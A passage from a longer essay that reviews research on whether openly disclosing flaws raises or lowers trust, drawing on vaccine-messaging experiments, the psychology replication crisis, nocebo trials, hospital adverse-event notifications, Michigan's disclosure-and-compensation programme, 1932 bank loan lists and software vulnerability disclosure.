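During the COVID-19 pandemic, health officials had to promote new vaccines that did not always work and occasionally had serious side effects. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested different descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine on more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans. Some descriptions were open about its good features and some about its bad ones, such as being less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine. Others were vague and reassuring, and called the vaccine "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable".

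Telling people openly about the vaccine's bad features made them less willing to have it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to have the vaccine, and it lowered their trust in the authorities and increased their belief in conspiracy theories.

Trust in a system and trust in the people who run it can therefore move in opposite directions. The hospital's calculation hid this possibility by using a single figure for lost trust. If a vaccine is worse than people think, some loss of confidence in it is accurate. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen says that people who hesitate after officials share bad news openly do so for reasons, so officials can still explain why the vaccine is worth having. Someone who suspects that officials are hiding something is harder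 to answer, because the answer comes from the same officials.

These results are stronger evidence against vague reassurance than against silence. A person who reads that side effects are "acceptable" can tell that the writer has avoided giving a number, whereas the visitors to Ibsen's baths had no sign that anything was being withheld.

Officials can also be specific and still slant what they say. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022) reports two experiments in which Cambridge researchers rewrote persuasive messages to make them balanced. The new versions gave risks as well as benefits, said how good the evidence was, and corrected likely misunderstandings in advance. The first experiment was about COVID-19 vaccines. According to the Communication Initiative, which collects research on communication for development workers, it tested 2,928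 British adults in April 2021 and took its persuasive message from the National Health Service's website. The second was about nuclear power stations.

Readers found the balanced vaccine message as trustworthy as the persuasive one, and the balanced nuclear power message more trustworthy than the persuasive one. In both experiments, people who began with a negative or neutral opinion of the subject trusted the balanced version more. The vaccine messages did not differ in their effect on people's intention to be vaccinated. The persuasive nuclear message led to more support for nuclear power, even though readers trusted it less.

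An official who wants agreement today therefore has some reason to leave out the drawbacks. But leaving them out has a downside among doubters, the people a vaccination campaign most needs to reach. An official who tests a message only on colleagues may never notice this.

### Admitting doubt before the bad news arrives

A confident statement may also damage trust more if events later contradict it. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues tested this in November 2020, before most people knew how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). They asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine on the news. For one group, the representative said that the vaccine was 60 per cent effective and that the country would be able to lift its restrictions. For the other, the representative said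 that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that the country might be able to do so. Everyone then read that, according to the most reliable research, the figure was nearer 40 per cent.

After the announcement, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine, so the confident version had no advantage. After the bad news, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but more among people who had heard the confident version. The extra fall was about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Researchers usually call an effect of that size small to moderate. At the end, the groups still clearly differed in trust. The difference in willingness was smaller, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and could be due to chance.

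The true figure fell outside even the cautious range, so admitting doubt helped even though the admission understated the uncertainty. But the confident representative also made a firmer promise about lifting restrictions, and some people may have reacted to that promise.

Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, isolated the effect of adding a range to an estimate. On 22 December 2020 they gave 2,165 people in Britain an estimate of either the effectiveness or the safety of a hypothetical vaccine. Some saw only a single figure, others saw the same figure with a range around it, and others saw the figure and range with an explanation of why nobody could be more exact. Later in the survey, participants read an update from the manufacturer that reported a result at the bad end of the range.

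Adding the range did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. The only negative effect was that people who read about safety and got the full explanation, which mentioned that some side effects might emerge later, rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale. After the disappointing update on effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to have the vaccine than people who had seen only the single figure. The safety results were similar but too weak to be sure of. The rate of serious side effects had risen from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, yet 36 per cent of people who had seen no range said the vaccine was about as safe as they had expected, perhaps because they thought of both numbers as tiny.

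This evidence is most useful to someone who only suspects a flaw. Before the chemist's letter arrived, Stockmann could have said that he was having the water tested and did not yet know the result. If people react to such a statement as they did to the ranges, it would have done little harm at first and softened the news later. But the evidence may not apply to the resort, because its visitors could easily go elsewhere while they waited, whereas people in a pandemic had few alternatives to a vaccine.

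Emphasising unjustified doubt does harm. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to state on its website that vaccines do not cause autism, but later changed the text to say that studies had not ruled out a link. Researchers showed 2,989 American adults the old version, the new version or neither (LISAvienna). Readers of the new version thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to be vaccinated themselves (University of Copenhagen, 2026). These effects did not depend on political affiliation (Nautilus).

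The new text did not reveal a flaw, because scientists broadly agree that there is no link. But it is hard to call the text strictly false, since no set of studies can exclude every possible link. A half-truth can evidently alarm people as well as reassure them. The co-author Lau Lilleholt Harpviken says that stressing uncertainty where scientists agree can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence". A holder can therefore judge a disclosure by whether users end up with about as much doubt as the evidence warrants. Trust alone is a poor measure, since a well-written falsehood could raise it.

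### Telling people that a science is unreliable

In the 2010s, psychologists repeated published experiments in their field and could not reproduce many of the results. The best-known project repeated 100 studies and counted 39 as successfully replicated. Some psychologists feared that discussing this *replication crisis* in public would destroy trust in their work, while others thought that people would admire the honesty.

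Farid Anvari and Daniël Lakens tested these predictions in *The Replicability Crisis and Public Trust in Psychological Science* (2018), with 1,129 mostly European participants. One group read about failed replications. A second also read about the questionable practices that helped cause them, such as reporting only the analyses that worked. A third read about both, and about the reforms that psychologists were proposing. All three groups trusted past research less than a control group that had not read about the crisis. Learning about the reforms did not restore trust or increase support for public funding of psychology.

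Tobias Wingen and colleagues found a similar result in *No Replication, No Trust?* (2020). Trust in psychologists was much lower among people who read that 39 of 100 studies had replicated than among people who read that 83 had. The researchers then tried to restore trust by describing new practices such as making data public, by explaining why replications fail, and, in the last experiment, by adding that replication rates had recovered. None of this clearly raised trust. A holder would find the last attempt the most discouraging, because it suggests that announcing a successful repair may not undo the effect of announcing the flaw.

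Methner and colleagues (2023) suspected that these texts, at 160 to about 300 words, were too short to explain the reforms, so they made an animated video in two versions. The first spent seven and a half minutes on how psychologists do research, what the crisis was and what had caused it. The second added three and a half minutes on reforms, including changes in how psychologists publish, teach and hire. The researchers showed one of the versions to each of 390 people in Germany, most of whom had never heard of the crisis.

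| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | Crisis only | Crisis and reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology researchers | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Current findings | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Findings from before the crisis | 4.4 | 3.7 |

Viewers who learned about the reforms trusted researchers and current findings slightly more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also trusted older findings a good deal less, presumably because explaining the reforms involves explaining what psychologists used to do badly. This is close to the reaction one would hope for, since the older findings deserve more doubt.

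The three teams' results differ partly because of sample size. Wingen's repair groups had fewer than 100 people each, and a study with groups that small would miss an effect the size of Methner's more than half the time. But sample size can't account for all of the disagreement, because Anvari and Lakens had about 280 people in each group and would probably have detected the effect. The length and style of the explanation given to participants may also have mattered. The audience may have mattered too, since Methner's participants had volunteered for a scientific study, many of them in person, and were probably more interested in science than most people are.

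Methner and colleagues also had no group that heard nothing about the crisis. Their result shows that explaining the reforms is better for trust than explaining the crisis alone, but trust could still have been lower than before anyone mentioned the subject. Wingen compared announcing that 39 studies replicated with announcing that 83 did, whereas someone who has bad news usually has to choose between sharing it and saying nothing.

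Admitting an error seems to improve readers' opinion of a scientist without much changing their trust in the field. In five experiments published in *Public Understanding of Science* in 2025, a total of 2,420 Americans read a made-up news article about a professor whose discovery had failed to replicate. The professor said in one version that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect", stood by the finding in another, and declined to comment in a third. Readers thought the professor who admitted the error was more competent, more honest and better intentioned. Their trust in psychology, medicine and science in general was about the same whichever version they read.

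In the last of these experiments, the researchers changed the third version so that nobody had asked the professor for a comment. The admission again made the professor seem more trustworthy, but it lowered support for public funding of science. The researchers advise caution about this drop in support, which was small and did not extend to funding for psychology.

Every reader in these experiments already knew that the finding had failed to replicate. The results therefore support admitting a flaw once it is public, but they do not show whether to reveal one that is still unknown. They also show how the interests of the person who admits a flaw can differ from those of their institution. A doctor who admits an error may gain respect, while the hospital gains none and pays the compensation.

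### Whether people expect too much of science

Philosophers have used evidence of this kind to argue that openness can backfire even when nobody has done anything wrong. *Lying increases trust in science* (Hyde, 2025) starts from the paradox that trust in science is supposed to require transparency, yet transparency often seems to reduce it. Hyde argues that being open about good news raises trust, while being open about bad news lowers it. In Hyde's view, bad news lowers trust so much because many people idealise scientists as impartial and never wrong, so any truthful account of real scientists will disappoint them.

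Hyde's *There Is a Cost to Being Honest About Science* (2025) gives two examples for general readers. Trust in American doctors fell after a law required them to disclose their links to drug companies. In 2009, hackers released thousands of emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Some readers who did not know how scientists normally talk about their data thought they had found a conspiracy, but several inquiries cleared the scientists of wrongdoing.

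If only good news raises trust, an institution with bad news could raise trust by lying. Hyde rejects this noble lie as a fake solution, because most people think such lies are wrong and the truth usually comes out. The better remedy is to teach people that scientists are fallible and biased but can still do good work.

Stephen John had used the same emails in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018) to reach a more radical conclusion. Most people cannot check scientific claims, so they accept them on the assumption that scientists assert only what meets a high standard of evidence. They also have a rough idea of how scientists work, and if that idea is wrong, seeing how scientists really work can lead them to reject well-supported claims. John concludes that scientists have no general duty to be open about their practices, or even to be sincere. A climate scientist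 who privately doubts a well-established finding may do best to report it anyway, since the public needs to rely on what the field has established.

The vaccine experiments fit Hyde's simple rule only in part. Bad news lowered acceptance of the vaccine but raised trust in the authorities who reported it. The rule could still hold if an official's honesty counts as good news, but it would then be less useful as a guide, because almost any frank announcement contains both bad news about the system and good news about the speaker. The findings on failed replications fit the rule better, since news of the failures lowered trust and brief good news about reforms did not restore it.

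It is less clear that idealisation is the cause. If it were, one might expect the people with most faith in science to take bad news hardest. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center showed people news stories about problems in science and found small adverse effects on their trust and beliefs, but none on their support for funding science. Among people who already trusted science, those who thought the stories were typical were more likely to believe that science corrects its own mistakes, while among people with little trust, those who thought so were less likely to believe it. This looks like the opposite of what idealisation predicts, though some people may trust science because they have a realistic view of it. A proper test would first measure how perfect people think scientists are, and then how disappointed they are by bad news.

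A related dispute is whether scientists lose credibility when they disclose the values that influence their work. Kevin Elliott and colleagues (2017) found signs that they do. Other researchers repeated the experiment and found no such penalty. Readers responded instead to the scientist's conclusion about whether a chemical was harmful.

The experiment on the CDC's website supports John, since a statement that a lawyer could defend gave readers a worse understanding of the evidence. But the balanced messages in the Cambridge experiments also told ordinary readers about uncertainty and weak evidence, and their trust did not fall. People with only a rough idea of how science works can apparently cope with a good deal of openness if the writer explains what the uncertainty means and how large it is.

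John's argument is also about practices that look bad to outsiders but are normal, whereas users would still care about a flaw if they understood the system perfectly. Psychology really had published many results that did not hold up, so people who lost some trust in them were correcting a mistake. A hospital that hides badly cleaned instruments cannot use the climate scientists' excuse that outsiders would think badly of a normal practice.

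### When a warning causes the symptom

Hearing about a danger can make people ill. Doctors call this the *nocebo effect*, the counterpart of the placebo effect. Patients who expect a symptom are more likely to notice or develop it, and may then blame a treatment that did not cause it.

Antonello Silvestri and colleagues demonstrated this in 2003 with atenolol, a heart drug that had a reputation for causing erectile dysfunction. They gave it to 96 men with heart disease or high blood pressure who had no sexual problems. A third of the men did not know which drug they were taking, a third knew its name but not its possible sexual side effects, and a third knew both. After three months, one of the 32 men in the first group reported erectile dysfunction, compared with five in the second and ten in the third. The researchers then gave the affected men sildenafil (Viagra) and a placebo at different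 times. The placebo worked as well as the sildenafil for all but one man.

In 2007, Nicola Mondaini and colleagues published a similar trial of finasteride, a drug for an enlarged prostate. They told only some of the men that the drug could cause sexual problems and that these were uncommon. After a year, 24 of the 55 men who had been warned (44 per cent) reported at least one such problem, compared with 8 of the 52 who had not (15 per cent).

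Both trials were small, and the men who were warned may have reported more problems partly because a doctor's warning makes an embarrassing problem easier to mention. But the differences are large, and unlike most of the experiments on trust, these trials followed real patients for months.

The most thorough study of this kind is SAMSON, a British trial of statins, which lower cholesterol. James Howard, Frances Wood and colleagues recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects that began within two weeks. Each received twelve bottles, one for each month of a year, in random order. Four contained a statin, four identical placebo tablets and four nothing. Participants rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a phone every day. The average was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. Scores therefore rose by 7.4 points on placebo and 8.3 on the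 statin, so about 90 per cent of the increase came with taking any tablet, whether or not it contained the drug.

SAMSON shows how an expectation, wherever it comes from, can give people real symptoms from a harmless tablet. It did not test a warning, because all the participants already had bad experiences with statins and had probably heard about the drugs' reputation. The trial also shows that the truth can help. The researchers told the participants their own results, and six months after the trial half of them were taking statins again.

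A holder has to take this seriously because it adds to the harm a disclosure can do. Suppose a clinic writes to 10,000 people that a faulty implant may cause tiredness and headaches. Both are common anyway, so some recipients will start noticing them, feel worse and perhaps ask a surgeon to remove a working implant. The danger should be smaller when the letter doesn't describe a symptom. People who learn that a laboratory mixed up some blood samples will worry, but they won't have a particular symptom to look for.

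The trials are not a good reason to stay silent, however. Eight of the men who had not heard about finasteride's side effects had sexual problems, and they had less reason to suspect the drug or ask to stop taking it. A warning about side effects is useful mainly to the people who will really have them, and a doctor can seldom identify those people beforehand.

Doctors and ethicists have therefore looked for less harmful ways to inform patients. One is to present the numbers differently. Annette O'Connor and colleagues (1996) told some patients what proportion of people have side effects from a flu vaccine, and told others what proportion do not. Similar numbers in each group chose to be vaccinated, but the second group had fewer side effects and missed less work. Patients lose very little information this way, since anyone can work out one figure from the other. But it would be misleading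 for a doctor to stress the 99 per cent who stay healthy when the other 1 per cent might die.

Rebecca Wells and Ted Kaptchuk (2012) propose tailoring what doctors disclose to the side effect, the illness and the patient. A doctor would always mention side effects that are dangerous or need prompt treatment, but might leave out vague, harmless ones, such as mild tiredness, if the patient seems likely to develop them from being told about them. This relies heavily on the doctor's judgement of a patient they may have known for only ten minutes. The doctor would still be withholding information, since the patient would not know that anything had been left out, and a doctor who dislikes difficult conversations might be too quick to judge patients suggestible.

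Winfried Häuser and colleagues (2012) discuss a proposal they call *permitted non-information*, which avoids this problem. The doctor explains that hearing about mild side effects can bring them on, and asks whether the patient would rather not hear about them. A patient who would rather not has made the choice herself, and the doctor can state the whole policy openly, so it satisfies the publicity condition. The question may make some patients wonder what they are missing, but they can ask. A hospital takes the same approach when it asks patients whether they want the details of an error in its records. This would not work for an actionable flaw, because a patient cannot sensibly decline a warning without knowing whether she would need to act on it.

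### Free will and cheating

*The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008), by Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler, seemed to confirm Smilansky's fear about bad behaviour. In their first experiment, 30 students read one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick, one of which said that scientists now regard free will as an illusion. The students then did 20 sums on a computer. The researchers told them that a fault would make the answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar in time, and asked them to press it. Students who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear on about 14 of the sums, and the others on about 10.

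In the second experiment, students read a series of statements and then marked their own answers to a test, paying themselves a dollar for each correct one. They shredded their answer sheets, so nobody could check. Those who had read statements against free will took more money on average than students who had read other statements and students whose tests the researchers had marked.

The results became famous, but later researchers had difficulty repeating them. A team from the project that repeated 100 psychology studies ran the first experiment with about twice as many students and found no clear difference. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020) then ran five studies with about 2,500 people in all, using the same or very similar methods, and also largely failed to reproduce the results. They had difficulty even changing what people believed about free will. Nadelhoffer had some interest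 in this outcome because he has argued that philosophers should help to dispel belief in free will. However, his team registered the plans for four of the studies in advance, which limits how far researchers can steer the results.

Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2023), including Schooler, combined 145 experiments in which researchers had tried to weaken people's belief in free will. Ninety-five were unpublished, which matters because journals are more likely to publish positive results, so a review of published work alone would exaggerate the effect. The texts and films reduced belief in free will by about 0.3 standard deviations. After correcting for publication bias and small samples, Genschow's team found little evidence that this changed how people behaved or judged others.

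The famous experiments therefore give Smilansky very little support. They do not refute him either, because texts that weaken belief in free will so slightly might have no visible effect even if he is right. Suppose, for illustration, that cheating rises by 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation that belief falls. A text that lowers belief by 0.3 standard deviations would then raise cheating by only 0.06, and researchers would need more than 4,000 people in each group to detect this reliably. Smilansky was worried about a society that had given up the belief altogether, which nobody can create in a laboratory. But anyone who wants to keep the public in error needs some evidence that the truth would harm people, and these experiments no longer seem to provide it.

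### Short texts and undiscovered secrets

Nearly all the experiments on trust gave people a few paragraphs or a short video and questioned them immediately. Real news about a flaw may continue for months, with rival experts, lawyers and frightened relatives adding to it. The effect of a single text may wear off within days, or it may grow as people talk to each other. Stedtnitz and colleagues asked only a few questions about age and education between presenting their estimate and the bad news, while a real vaccination campaign would have taken months to find out that it had been too optimistic.

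The people in these experiments also had little at stake. Most of the experiments asked about a vaccine that did not exist, and nobody had to get vaccinated after saying they would. The answers are still useful for comparing two messages, since saying yes is equally easy in both groups, but they are a weak guide to how many people would refuse a real vaccine after a real announcement.

People are not always good at explaining their own distrust. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 per cent said that scientists' and politicians' communication about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and most of these complained that messages were incomprehensible or lacked information. Yet when participants ranked sample messages by trustworthiness, they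 ranked a fully transparent one no higher than one that gave only the benefits, in the most flattering form. They may have been unable to tell what the second message left out, which is also why such messages work.

The largest gap is that none of the trust experiments tests how users react when they discover that somebody knew about a flaw and kept quiet. In the hospital's calculation, the trust lost through such a discovery decided whether silence was worth the risk. Batteux and colleagues come closest, because their participants learned that an official had been too confident, but the official might have made an honest mistake. People would probably react more strongly if they learned that the official had seen the lower figure and hidden it. Researchers could test this by telling one group about a flaw at once and another group after a delay, adding that somebody had known all along.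 Even then, participants would be judging an invented official they had never relied on, which is very different from learning that their own hospital had kept a secret.

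## What happened when flaws were disclosed, and what users say they want

### A letter about a tiny risk

In 2004 the University of Washington Medical Center in Seattle faced almost the same decision as the hospital in the invented example. A faulty machine had failed to disinfect its endoscopes, the flexible tubes doctors use to look inside the body, and about 600 patients might have caught an infection, though scientists thought the risk was tiny. The hospital wrote to all the patients anyway, and *The Seattle Times* put the news on its front page (O'Reilly, 2010, *Large-scale adverse events deserve disclosure, study says*). Nobody found an infection caused by the fault, and no patient sued.

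Four years later, Prouty and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 266 of these patients, and 127 replied (*Patients' experiences with disclosure of a large-scale adverse event*, 2013). Of those who replied, 98 per cent thought the hospital had been right to tell them, although 64 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that the fault might harm their health. Sixty per cent had a better opinion of the hospital's honesty than before, and 31 per cent had a better opinion of its care. When asked about errors in general, 94 per cent wanted hospitals to report them even when the risk was low, and 28 per cent said that such news would make them anxious.

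Half the patients did not reply, and they may have been less pleased. But even if every one of them thought the hospital was wrong, nearly half of all 266 patients would still have supported it. A more serious weakness is that the patients answered four years afterwards, when most must have realised that the fault had not made them ill, so we don't know how they would have answered in the week the letter came.

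Most respondents had worried, but almost all of them still preferred to know. Many said they had a right to information about their own health. The hypothetical hospital's calculation did not include this right.

A teaching hospital in Toronto fared worse after it discovered that staff had not fully cleaned its prostate biopsy equipment and offered tests to more than 900 men. HCPLive's *Is Keeping Patients in the Dark about Adverse Events Worth the Risk?* reports that the tests found no infection linked to the equipment, but that the hospital still faced a class action for $100 million. The patients' lawyers chose that figure, so it is a poor guide to what a court would award. Still, a hospital deciding whether to write such a letter cannot know whether its patients will react like those in Seattle or those in Toronto.

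### Notifying thousands of veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs about 150 hospitals for military veterans, has sent many more of these letters. *Full Disclosure* (Orenstein, 2011) describes the lapses behind about 13,000 of them. In Miami, staff cleaned a colonoscopy tube at the end of each day instead of after each patient. In Murfreesboro, Tennessee, a wrongly connected valve may have exposed patients for more than five years. Dental technicians in St. Louis washed instruments by hand when they should have sterilised them.

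Hébert noted in *Disclosure after large-scale events* that until 2015 nobody had studied how such letters change patients' use of hospitals. Todd Wagner and colleagues then examined five notifications about possible exposure to hepatitis B, hepatitis C and HIV. They compared 9,638 patients who might have been exposed with 45,274 who had used the same hospitals earlier or neighbouring ones. They measured how much testing and later use of health care had changed in each group, and took the difference between the two changes as the effect of the notification. This guards against mistaking a general trend, such as a rise in HIV testing everywhere, for an effect of the letters.

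Most patients acted on the letters, which raised testing for each virus by 73 to 77 percentage points, though African-American patients were less likely than white patients to return to the VA for follow-up tests. The response was even stronger in St. Louis. The Veterans Health Administration's *VA Continues Reusable Medical Equipment Notification for Veterans* (2011) records that the clinic reached 1,769 of the 1,812 people who might have been affected, that 143 declined a test or an appointment, and that 1,606 had received results by January 2011.

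Some patients also stayed away from the VA after the dental lapses. They had less preventive and restorative dental work there for about a year, but had returned by 18 months. Notified patients in general became more likely to use hospitals outside the VA, though the size and timing of the increase depended on the kind of care. John Daigh, a VA inspector, told Orenstein he feared that a letter about dirty equipment might frighten people out of having a colonoscopy, and that missed cancers could then kill more veterans than the equipment would. The risk of infection from a routine endoscopy was about 1 in 1.5 million. The changes in where and whether patients sought care partly support his fear. A year of reduced dental care is less harmful than a missed cancer, but a hospital should still count it as a harm. Moving to another hospital is harder to classify, since the patient may be making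 a choice that the letter made possible.

By late 2011 the VA had tested nearly 12,000 of the veterans who received letters. Fifteen had hepatitis B, 44 had hepatitis C and seven had HIV, or about one person in 180 overall. Officials had not linked any of these infections to the equipment, but the VA treated all 66 people for free. *Public Health Response to a Large-scale Endoscopy Infection Control Lapse*, by Willmore, Ellis and Etches, reports a similar result from a Canadian clinic. Testing there found 17 new cases of hepatitis and none of HIV, and patients who had a procedure within a week of an infected person were no more likely to be infected.

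The 66 veterans benefited from being tested. But if they did not catch their infections from the equipment, testing any other 12,000 veterans would probably have helped about as many, so their cases support routine testing more than they support disclosing small risks. Orenstein also quotes an official estimate that 10,000 veterans chosen at random would include 370 with HIV. This is little reason to find the seven cases reassuring, because the estimated rate is several times the national one and seems to count people who already knew they were infected.

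The lack of a proven link does not rule out that the lapses infected someone. Investigators of the VA lapses tried to compare the viruses of newly diagnosed patients with those of infected people who had the same procedure at about the same time. The viruses of two throat-examination patients did not match those of their possible sources. The investigators could not make the comparison for colonoscopies because the four possible sources declined to take part.

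The distress could also last. Gary Simpson, an army veteran, learned three years after a colonoscopy in Murfreesboro that he might have been exposed. His tests were negative, but he told Orenstein that he still worried every day, and that the worry kept him awake and had strained his marriage. Somebody had told him that a virus could lie dormant and show up later. A VA official said that tests can give a definite answer within six months, so a clearer explanation might have spared Simpson much of this worry.

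### How the telling went wrong

Many VA patients objected more to how they heard about an adverse event than to being told. Maguire, Bokhour and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the implementation of a national disclosure policy for large-scale adverse events*, interviewed 97 people about nine notifications, each involving between 168 and 6,805 patients. Some letters had waited weeks for approval from senior officials, and many patients saw the story in the news before their letters arrived. One hospital director thought the delay made the hospital look as if it was hiding something.

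Patients disliked the certified letters that most hospitals sent, and would have preferred a telephone call from someone who could answer questions. Staff complained that the letters left out details patients needed to judge their own risk. Waiting two weeks for test results made people more anxious. These complaints support Bostrom's suggestion that when partial information is hazardous, the remedy is often more information.

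Some patients trusted the VA more afterward because it had found the mistake, told them and cleaned up the clinic. Others had distrusted it for years and took the letter as confirmation. A disclosure probably cannot do much about that reaction, which depends on what the hospital did long before. Maguire's team spoke to patients and their families at only four of the nine hospitals, partly because some directors feared that interviews would upset people who were still recovering. The study may therefore have missed the worst experiences.

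The notifications were also hard on the people who made them. Employees feared for their jobs, and three of the nine hospitals changed their leaders during or after the disclosure. Some leaders worried that staff who had seen this would hesitate to report the next error. Lawsuits followed several of the VA's disclosures about endoscopes between 2009 and 2011. Elwy, Maguire and colleagues (2021), in *From implementation to sustainment*, take the lawsuits as a sign of how distressed many patients were. A hospital director therefore has personal reasons to conclude that patients are too fragile to be told.

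### Admitting errors in Michigan

Many doctors and hospital managers fear lawsuits more than upsetting patients. Most patients injured by medical errors never sue, and many do not know that there was an error, so telling them could lead to claims they would not otherwise have made. David Studdert and colleagues modeled this in 2007 and concluded that disclosure could well increase what hospitals pay.

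Since July 2001, the University of Michigan Health System has investigated each liability claim itself. It admits fault and offers compensation if it finds an error; otherwise, it explains why it found none and goes to court if necessary. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims from before and after the change.

| | Before | After |
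|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Closed claims that led to a payment | 50.5% | 42.8% |

The "after" figures in the first two rows begin in February 2003, when the programme was complete, and the others begin in July 2001. The total cost of claims fell by 59 per cent relative to the health system's revenue. Most of the clear improvement was in lawsuits. Claims that never reached a court also became less common, but this could have been due to chance.

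The disaster that managers had feared did not happen, but the figures do not prove that honesty caused the improvement. The researchers had no comparison hospital. Michigan had restricted malpractice suits in 1994, and claims against doctors fell across the state from 2000 to 2007. The health system's actuaries had expected its claims to continue at the old rate, but the actual rate was more than a quarter lower. This is some evidence that the programme helped, though weaker than a comparison with another hospital would have provided. Richard Boothman, who ran the programme, was also one of the researchers.

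Even if the programme did cause the change, disclosure was only one part of it. The health system also offered money, worked to make care safer and refused to pay weak claims just to get rid of them. A hospital that admitted an error without offering compensation might do much worse. Michigan also did not record which claims began with a patient and which began with its own admission, so nobody can tell how many claims disclosure created. Studdert's team had predicted that disclosure would create claims, and other changes may have hidden that effect.

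The savings are not necessarily good news for patients. The health system paid 53 claims a year before the programme and 32 a year afterwards. Perhaps care became safer and fewer people were injured, or some people who would once have sued were satisfied with an apology. The drop could also reflect errors that staff did not disclose, a possibility Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge.

Staff also reported more incidents, including events that had harmed nobody, even though they knew the hospital would tell patients about their mistakes. Reports rose from 2,660 in the financial year 2001 to 15,650 in 2008. This is encouraging because a hospital cannot disclose flaws that its staff hide.

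Several other hospitals have since copied the programme. *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) found that 5 per cent of the events handled this way led to a claim or lawsuit. Ninety-one per cent of the events did not qualify for compensation, and the median payment for those that did was $75,000. The 5 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the same patients would have sued if the hospital had said nothing.

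Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) used comparison hospitals in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*. Trends in new claims and legal costs were better at some of the hospitals with a programme, and no hospital did worse. However, LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023) reanalysed the results in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims* and reported three serious statistical flaws. All three researchers had taken part in an earlier study of a similar programme in Tennessee, so hostility to the idea is unlikely to explain their criticism. A later review, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, lists three studies in which such programmes reduced both claims and costs.

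Hospitals may also be better at openness when it is easy. *Case Outcomes in a Communication-and-Resolution Program in New York Hospitals* describes hospitals that were good at explaining events nobody could have prevented. They were less consistent about offering money when their own care had been poor, which is when the truth is hardest for the hospital to tell and the patient needs it most.

*Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026) reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance schemes, now require hospitals to state whether they have one of these programmes. Yet few hospitals carry them out consistently, and harmed patients often hear much less than they want to. The Australian state of Victoria has gone further and made disclosure of serious events a legal duty, but *Patient and Family Perspectives on Statutory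 Duty of Candour* (Adams, Bowditch and colleagues, 2026) found that evidence about how such laws affect patients was still limited.

### Naming banks in 1932

Lost trust can do more damage to a bank than to a hospital, because it can start a run. In early 1932, during the Great Depression, the US government created the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) to lend to banks that were short of cash. At first the RFC kept the borrowers' names secret. That summer Congress demanded regular reports on the loans, and in August newspapers began to print some of the names.

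Sriya Anbil, an economist at the Federal Reserve, measured the effect in *Managing Stigma During a Financial Crisis* (2018). She compared borrowers named in the newspapers with borrowers who were not, and estimated that the named banks lost 5 to 7 per cent more of their deposits. Both groups had needed help, so she could separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being weak.

A loss of that size is painful, but most depositors evidently stayed, and not all of the withdrawals harmed the people who made them. Deposits were uninsured in 1932 and thousands of banks failed in those years, so moving savings out of a bank that was about to fail was a good decision. But the lists did not help depositors identify such a bank, because they included both sound banks that had borrowed as a precaution and banks that were nearly insolvent. In the regulator's model of partial disclosure, the named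 banks really are bad, whereas the public in 1932 had to guess which of the listed banks were.

Banks that had not yet borrowed may have suffered more. Once a loan could put a bank's name in the newspaper, its managers had a reason to refuse help until it was too late. James Butkiewicz (1995) found evidence that RFC loans reduced bank failures until the lists appeared, after which much of the benefit disappeared. Disclosure in hospitals usually leads to tests and repairs, but here it discouraged banks from taking the loans the government had set up to help them.

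Two reforms have changed the problem since then. The US government has insured deposits up to a limit since 1934, so most households have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. Since 2010, the Federal Reserve has also had to publish by law the names of banks that borrow from it, but only after about two years. Depositors know that the Federal Reserve makes these loans and can eventually check which banks received them, while a bank in trouble can borrow without alarming anyone at the time.

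But depositors can now run much faster. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank in California announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and was trying to raise money. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, and its customers, many of them technology companies, knew one another. They withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and regulators closed the bank the morning after. The bank had announced a flaw before it had finished the repair. Anbil's 5 to 7 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the effect of an announcement today. It is probably too high for an insured household and could be far too low for a bank full of large, uninsured deposits.

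### Publishing flaws in software

Disclosure can also push a company to repair its product, as the model of software deadlines predicted. In a 2010 study of how quickly software makers released patches, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang found that once a flaw became public, the chance that the software's maker would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times.

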